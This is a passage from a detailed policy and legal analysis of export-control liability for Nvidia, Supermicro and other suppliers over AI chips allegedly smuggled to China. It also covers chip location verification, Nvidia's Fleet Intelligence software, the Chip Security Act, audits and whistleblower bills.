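In all three settlements, the company or its own subsidiary supplied the restricted customer, and Seagate had announced beforehand that it would. BIS could start from the company's invoices, the customer's restricted status and the absence of a licence, without having to trace products through a foreign reseller.

The server makers in the current cases sold to companies they could apparently supply lawfully, and somebody else allegedly sent the machines to China. To penalise one of these server makers, BIS would have to trace the goods through the records of foreign buyers and freight companies, and usually show what the seller's staff knew. Seagate and Applied had misread the rules, which is no defence to a charge of exporting without a licence. A server maker that believed a forged lease has a much stronger defence, because it may not have broken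 any rule.

However, BIS will evidently hold a supplier responsible for a customer's contractor when the contractor's name is in the supplier's own paperwork. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a penalty against an exporter whose goods went to a restricted company that its customer had chosen to assemble and test the customer's products. The exporter's screening missed the company's name because of a data-entry error. The Megaspeed charges, by contrast, concern a customer whose name was allegedly kept out of the paperwork.

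TSMC's position is closer to the settled cases than any server maker's, because it made the Sophgo chip directly for a Chinese company. Reuters' unnamed sources mentioned a penalty of more than $1 billion. If BIS used the limit of twice the transactions' value, the transactions would have to be worth more than $500 million. Officials have published neither figure.

A supplier with a licence can also break the rules even if none of its chips go missing. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, agreed in February 2026 to pay $1 million over several violations. According to Edwards, one was failing to keep the records its licence required of product demonstrations in China. If Nvidia's H200 licences required checks inside China, the company could face a similar charge, since its general counsel, Tim Teter, knew of no such checks.

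### When does a company answer for its employees?

A criminal conviction under the export-control statute can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. The fine can exceed $1 million, a small sum for a large company, because another federal law allows courts to fine an offender up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Courts can also order forfeiture of the proceeds. Forfeiture made up $45 million of Cadence's total.

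Prosecutors rely on the intentions of a company's staff because a company has none of its own. Under federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The employee need not be senior, and a company policy against the conduct is not a complete defence. In its settlement with BIS, Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred the technology, and no one had to show that the chief executive in California knew.

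Under this doctrine, prosecutors could argue that Supermicro is guilty too if a jury finds that the two employees charged, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Steven Chang, wilfully diverted the servers. Selling servers was part of both men's jobs, and Supermicro received the money. Supermicro would answer that the two men deceived it. Courts recognise an exception for employees who act entirely against their employer's interests, as an embezzler does, but that exception is hard to apply to people who allegedly brought in $2.5 billion of sales.

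Prosecutors have probably chosen not to charge Supermicro, and they could still do so. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company should consider, among other things, how senior the wrongdoers were, how good the compliance programme was and whether the company cooperated. Liaw's seat on the board counts against Supermicro, while the holds its compliance staff placed on shipments count in its favour. Prosecutors may also find the company more useful as a source of documents and witnesses than as a defendant, at least until Liaw's trial.

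Prosecutors have not charged any current Nvidia employees in the Megaspeed or Supermicro cases. The Taiwanese indictment over forged inspection records includes a former Nvidia employee, but the charges are under Taiwanese law and remain unproven. A US case against Nvidia would need evidence that someone at the company knew about a violation and took part anyway.

### Losing the right to export

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any part in transactions subject to the EAR. Other businesses may not take part in export transactions with it. There are three main ways to get there:

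- BIS can impose a denial order as a sanction for a violation, usually as part of a settlement.
- The assistant secretary for export enforcement can issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent or ongoing violation, without hearing the company first. It lasts up to 180 days and is renewable, for up to a year at a time where there is a pattern of apparent violations.
- After certain criminal convictions, the Commerce Secretary can deny privileges for up to ten years and revoke existing licences. Conspiracy, smuggling and making false statements are among the offences that qualify.

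The third route gives a large company a strong reason to avoid pleading guilty, since the denial could cost it far more than the fine. Cadence's case suggests the danger is manageable, because its reported settlement terms were payments and probation.

A full denial order against Nvidia or Supermicro is hard to imagine, because it would stop their sales abroad and hurt American cloud companies that are equipping data centres overseas. BIS has preferred to suspend such orders, as it did for five years with Seagate, according to its 2023 press release. Seagate can keep exporting unless it breaks the terms. That threat is credible against a disk-drive maker but less so against Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, because everyone involved would know how much damage carrying it out would do.

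A milder use of the same power is to make payment of a civil penalty a condition of granting or keeping an export licence, which BIS says its rules allow for up to two years. The November 2026 rule requires licences for many more AI chip sales, so that condition would now matter more to suppliers than it did when Seagate settled.

### Credit for owning up

Companies that report their own violations usually pay less. Exyte, a German engineering company, told BIS that its Shanghai business had been involved in transferring more than 800 items to an SMIC company in Beijing without authorisation. The items were worth about $2.85 million, so the maximum penalty was over $5 million. Exyte paid $1.5 million, and Edwards attributes the reduction at least partly to the disclosure. By contrast, Cadence received only a 20% reduction because it had not cooperated fully, according to GRC Report's *Cadence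 to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*.

To get full credit, a company generally has to report a problem before the government has learned of it from another source and begun to investigate. This gives the company a reason to report early, when it may not yet know how many shipments are involved. It can send BIS a short first notice and a fuller account later.

Supermicro has almost certainly missed that chance for the sales in the indictment, and so has Nvidia for whatever BIS was already investigating at Megaspeed. Both can still earn some credit by cooperating. Nvidia may have another opportunity. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that the company is checking again whether some of its shipments of restricted products in Taiwan were lawful under US rules. The review doesn't mean Nvidia has found a violation, but if it finds one that officials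 don't know about, it could disclose it.

### Investors and the securities regulator

A supplier can get into trouble for what it told investors even if it never broke an export rule. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia, including whether its disclosures had misled investors (Prokerala, *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures*, 2026). Days later The New York Times reported an early-stage inquiry into the company's accounting (The New Indian Express, *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, 2026). The SEC would not say whether any investigation existed. Almazora (2026) reported in *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* that California's attorney general was also considering action.

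To prove fraud, the SEC would generally have to show that Nvidia or its executives misled investors about something important, and did so knowingly or recklessly. Jensen Huang's assurance in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion is an obvious statement to examine. The SEC would need to establish what Huang knew that month and show that investors would have cared. Megaspeed reportedly accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one year, a large sum but a small share of the business. Investors might have cared more about the risk that Nvidia would lose licences or face new controls.

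A case about internal controls would be easier for the SEC because it would not have to prove fraud. Nvidia has now reported serious weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, but those controls are not the same as its checks on customers. An export violation also does not automatically lead to a securities case. The SEC closed its investigation of Applied without taking action.

Shareholders have also filed derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. One shareholder filed such a complaint on 18 November 2026 over allegedly misleading filings connected with Megaspeed, according to Bot Mutiny. On 4 December, Rob Jennis, trustee of the Jennis Trust, filed another in Delaware against Huang and ten directors. He alleges that they breached their duties by reinstating Huang before the board had finished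 investigating him.

Jennis wants the court to award damages to Nvidia, make Huang give up compensation and order independent board oversight of export compliance, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Governance Probe Delays 10-Q as Jennis Trust Trustee Files Derivative Complaint* (2026). He will probably find it difficult to win, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess a board's choice of chief executive, and a claim that directors failed to supervise compliance generally requires proof of bad faith, such as consciously ignoring warnings. But shareholders can sometimes obtain internal documents through such cases, and those may be more useful to outsiders than the damages.

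### What Nvidia has faced so far

The heaviest consequences for Nvidia have come from its own board and the stock market, and they concern its management more than any finding of diversion. On 8 November 2026, the board opened an investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and he resigned a few days later. Barua reports in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee* that the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate him.

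Six days later, the board unanimously reinstated him. Nvidia said that the directors were satisfied with his candour, had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident that his return posed no national security risk. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), NBC News reported that President Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials had pressed the board to rehire him. If so, members of the administration that would decide whether to penalise Nvidia also helped to choose who runs it. The investigation into him was to continue, although the board had just endorsed him.

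On 4 December Nvidia told the SEC that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report, the first it had missed since 2006. It said senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy required. It also withdrew its earlier conclusion that its financial controls were effective, and said investors should no longer rely on the report on those controls by its auditor, PwC. Nvidia said none of this had caused a misstatement in its past accounts. It planned to file by 9 December.

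The same notice revealed that the investigation had grown. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investigation now covers possible export-control violations and a relationship between Ajay "Jay" Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at Supermicro. The relationship matters here because Supermicro buys Nvidia's chips and Puri ran the part of Nvidia that dealt with customers, but it is not evidence that either person helped a smuggler.

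Bot Mutiny adds that the outcomes of earlier hotline reports about a former executive had not reached the appropriate people. The notice does not say that those reports concerned diversion. Still, a company that loses track of complaints about a senior sales executive might also lose track of a warning about one of his customers. The board's investigators should find out where any such warnings went.

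Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on the day of the notice and had lost almost 45% since their record in October. The credit-rating agency S&P had put the company on watch for a possible downgrade the week before. Even if Nvidia had been worth only $1 trillion, which is far too low, a 7.8% fall would have cost shareholders $78 billion, about 76 times the $1.02 billion ceiling in the Supermicro example. Investors were reacting to several things, including uncertainty about the accounts and about Huang. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought the delay was most likely due to the need to add disclosures after Huang's testimony, in which case it would not be material. Shareholders' losses, unlike a fine, can also be reversed if the share price recovers.

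Outsiders have asked the government to act against Nvidia over diversion, but it has not yet done so. According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, the fifteen specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had deliberately blinded itself to violations, and whether it kept selling to customers or middlemen after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips. They argued that repeated smuggling cases formed a pattern that justified a closer look at the company.

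The pattern is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of guilt, because smugglers would want the chips in highest demand however careful the supplier was. The letter also has no legal force. A Justice Department spokesperson declined to discuss whether any investigation existed, and an unnamed source said that Nvidia was not the target of any existing investigation related to national security. Prosecutors normally reserve "target" for someone they have substantial evidence against and expect to charge, so a company can be under investigation without being a target. The source may have meant the word more loosely.

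The specialists' question about continued sales is much easier to answer than their other one. Prosecutors would need to know when Nvidia received evidence about each customer and what it shipped to that customer afterwards, directly or through a server maker.

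## How could a supplier's claims be checked?

Prosecutors can demand a supplier's records, but customers, investors and foreign governments mostly have to take its word. To check its claims, they need evidence that neither the supplier nor its customer can easily fake. Some of that evidence could come from the chips themselves.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification means using technology to confirm where a chip is after its sale. Phones find their position by satellite, but AI chips need a method based on signal delay, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the idea, but the method rests on simple physics:

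1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. The 150 km limit is safer as proof because a determined operator could use radio links, which are faster than fibre.

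Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds. The chip is within 8 × 150 = 1,200 km of the server, or 800 km if the signal went entirely by fibre. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away.

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Fastest reply by fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 9 ms | 14 ms |
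| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Beijing | 4,500 km | 30 ms | 45 ms |

An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. But a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network might take 30 milliseconds to reply, which is also consistent with Shenzhen. Because congestion varies, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. The method works badly near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from it, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about a millisecond to show it isn't in China, and signing the number could take longer than that.

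This would catch a false end user in Southeast Asia that ships its servers on to China, but not remote use, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia really is in Malaysia. It also would not show that a licensed Chinese buyer had passed its chips to another company in the same city. A smuggler could also extract a chip's secret key and use it in a device near the landmark, but would have to defeat each chip's security separately.

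The simplest way to evade the test is to keep the chip off the internet. The supplier would then know only that the chip had not responded, so it needs a rule for that case, such as making no further sales to a customer whose chips have not responded within a month of delivery. With that rule, Supermicro could have had a warning by about June 2025, because the servers that allegedly went to China that spring would not have responded from Southeast Asia and the replicas could not have responded at all. At Megaspeed's site in Malaysia, the test would have shown that the chips in the unopened crates were not responding, but not where they were, because a chip without power can't respond.

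### What does Fleet Intelligence measure?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does something similar. The customer installs and manages a small program, called an agent, that collects data on temperature, power use and faults. Nvidia says a further check, called attestation, uses cryptography to confirm a processor's integrity. The software estimates which country a chip is in from attestation data and the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to Reuters as reported in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

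The service is free, and the agent can read data but not change the customer's settings. Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, so H100s and H200s get the monitoring without that proof. This probably explains why Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that the software was not well suited to the H200. It also means the software would give weaker evidence about H100s like those in the Texas case.

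The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this might make it less useful against smugglers. Nvidia plans to require it for foreign neoclouds, which rent out computing power. That would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not a front company that claims to be building a data centre for its own use. Nvidia also hasn't explained how it would enforce the requirement on a customer that bought its servers from someone else.

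TechSpot reports that the agent sends its data, including the chips' location, to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. The customer sees the dashboard and Nvidia runs the system that holds the data, so BIS or a shareholder would apparently have to ask one of them for it. Fleet Intelligence could therefore make Nvidia's own checks much better without making Nvidia's claims any easier for outsiders to confirm. Nvidia could partly fix this by publishing how many chips should be reporting, how many are, and how many have not reported for more than a month.

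### Nvidia's objections to compulsory tracking

The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat. Its supporters include FDD Action (2026), a national-security lobby group.

Nvidia's best-known objection is the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would let an outsider into it. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group that backs the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids these features. That slightly overstates the protection. Under the version that Huizenga offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, nothing "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch. The Secretary would have no duty to require one, but this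 wording doesn't ban them. The supporters are right, though, that timing a reply needs neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s plan for encrypted phones to which the US government would hold a spare key. The comparison is weak, because Clipper would have let officials listen to calls, whereas a location check reveals only roughly where a machine is. The centre is more persuasive when it objects that any extra software can contain flaws, and that location systems that rely on a device's own report are easy to fool. The second objection is a good reason to estimate a chip's location from how long its signed reply takes to arrive, instead of asking the chip where it is.

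The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill recalling private conversations, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia now has software that estimates which country a chip is in, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for Blackwell and later chips. The industry's doubts about older chips and about scale are still reasonable, since nobody has run such a system across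 millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

### Who has which chip?

Knowing where a chip is helps little without a record of who should have it. Nvidia and the server makers each hold part of that record separately. If server makers reported which chips went into which servers and who bought them, a repair request from someone other than the recorded buyer, or from the wrong country, would stand out immediately. The record should use the identity number stored electronically in each chip rather than one on a sticker, which smugglers can move.

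Such a system would probably cost little, since the companies already keep most of the records. The main obstacle is that a server maker may not want to give its customer list to Nvidia, which also supplies its rivals, so BIS or a neutral organisation might have to hold the combined record. In the Megaspeed case, the record would have shown Nvidia which other sellers were still supplying the company after Nvidia blocked it. In the Supermicro case, it would have listed every server correctly until Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer, allegedly had them repacked for China. After that, it would have been wrong until someone asked to see the servers.

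Chris McGuire, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. They would have to reconstruct, years later, a record that the companies could have kept as they sold the machines.

The government could also require sellers to report who will run the hardware. BIS could then add up one buyer's purchases from every seller, which it can't do when each seller keeps certificates in its own files. With such a total for Company-1, BIS could have compared $2.5 billion of servers with the electricity available at the company's sites. It would have learned less about Megaspeed because, according to prosecutors, some of the orders meant for Megaspeed were in the names of Shao's companies. BIS will already receive end users' names in licence applications for the five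 countries in its November 2026 rule.

The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Huizenga's June text, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported AI chip. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved, from the designer to the distributor. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory. Rehman doesn't claim legal expertise, but the argument is sound, because a partial record can't reveal a buyer's total purchases. Filing would be a light burden for suppliers. The burden on BIS would be greater, because its small staff would have to follow up on whatever the record revealed.

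### Audits and surprise visits

An independent auditor could read the files on a random sample of orders to find out whether a supplier's staff did the checks they promised. Records of chips don't show this. The audit would catch careless reviews and managers who overrule their compliance staff, but it could miss a good forgery unless the auditor also called landlords and banks.

The auditor would have to report to someone outside the sales department. At Supermicro, such an auditor could have reported who lifted the holds on Company-1's shipments. At Nvidia, the auditor would start with the company's 2023 review of Megaspeed. Audit fees would be small for companies of this size, although a supplier might reasonably worry that prosecutors would use the findings. BIS has shown some support for audits by requiring them in settlements. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked Nvidia's board whether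 it has ever commissioned an independent evaluation.

Huizenga's June text is looser. Its requirement could be met with periodic audits or inventories at the end user's site, or with periodic statements from an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for. A company making such statements would have to keep control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Accepting these statements makes sense for a large American cloud company with a reputation to lose, but it still means relying on the operator's word. Megaspeed, as a Singaporean company, could have used such statements only if the Commerce Department had judged the company reliable.

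Rehman objects that inspections can be "periodic" without being unpredictable, and points out that nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. As the site-visit arithmetic showed, advance notice can make a careful count much less useful. Inspectors also need to repeat visits, because servers present in March may be gone by June.

Surprise visits cost little compared with the hardware. If two inspectors cost $20,000 for a week, including travel, ten visits would cost $200,000, or about 0.2% of a $90 million order. Access is harder, because a supplier has no right to enter a foreign data centre unless the buyer has agreed to it in the sales contract. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's staff reached the site but could not open the crates, so a contractual right to look inside would have helped them more than surprise. At Company-1's warehouse, a surprise visit would have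 left less time to relabel the replicas.

### Paying people to report diversion

The Singapore fraud cases began with an anonymous tip-off, which suggests that the people who sign the papers and move the boxes in a smuggling scheme may report it. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine it collected because of their information. For a fine the size of Applied Materials' $252.5 million, the payment would be about $25 million to $76 million.

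To receive an award, a whistleblower would have to give the department information it didn't already have, under penalty of perjury. Foreign citizens could qualify, which matters because most of the relevant warehouses are in Asia. People could report anonymously, though the department could require their names before paying. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. That deadline would make it harder for cases to stall quietly, as former officials say some did in 2025. An employee whose company retaliated could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

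In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, expects the programme to pay for itself. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower scheme, which helped bring in more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. The comparison may be too optimistic for chip smuggling, because a whistleblower's 30% share of a fine is worth nothing if a shell company can't pay it. The bill would therefore give people much more incentive to report large suppliers than the front companies that deceive them.

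In the Supermicro case, a worker who repacked servers into unmarked boxes could have exposed the scheme, but would have earned a large reward under the bill only if BIS had collected a fine from Company-1 or shown that Supermicro itself broke the rules. Supermicro's compliance staff might not have qualified immediately, because the bill restricts awards for information obtained through compliance or internal audit work. They could generally have claimed an award 120 days after raising the matter internally, or sooner if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. At Megaspeed, a warehouse employee could have told BIS what was in the crates and where they went next.

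### Where the bills stood on 9 December 2026

None of these proposals had become law. The table shows the status of the two bills that would help outsiders check suppliers' claims, and of the two other chip bills in the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a means of detecting whether exported AI chips have gone to China or other restricted destinations | In the House's final defence bill; neither chamber had passed it separately |
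| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward and protect whistleblowers | Passed the Senate in May 2026; awaiting a House vote |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the House's final defence bill |
| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | In the House's final defence bill |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill. The House could vote on it as soon as that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

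Congress passes a defence bill every year, so including the chip measures in it gives them a good chance of becoming law. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved their inclusion before the hearing. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's bill. China also opposes the new measures, and its embassy warned in July of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

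The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had already sent its own version to the full House in April, according to Congress Docket (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The bill is not among the three chip measures that The Business Times lists in the defence bill, so it may need a separate House vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't get one, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

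The Chip Security Act became weaker as it moved through Congress. The original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required location verification within 180 days. The June 2026 version allowed a year and made location verification one of several options. The version the House committee approved in March would have required reports to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, while the June version only allowed BIS's parent department to require them. That department could also waive the rules if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

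Negotiators may have changed these terms again before December. If they kept the June deadlines and the president signed the bill in December, the Commerce Department would have to propose rules by about September 2027 and put them into effect by December 2027. The rules would mainly affect later shipments, so they would provide little information about chips already smuggled.
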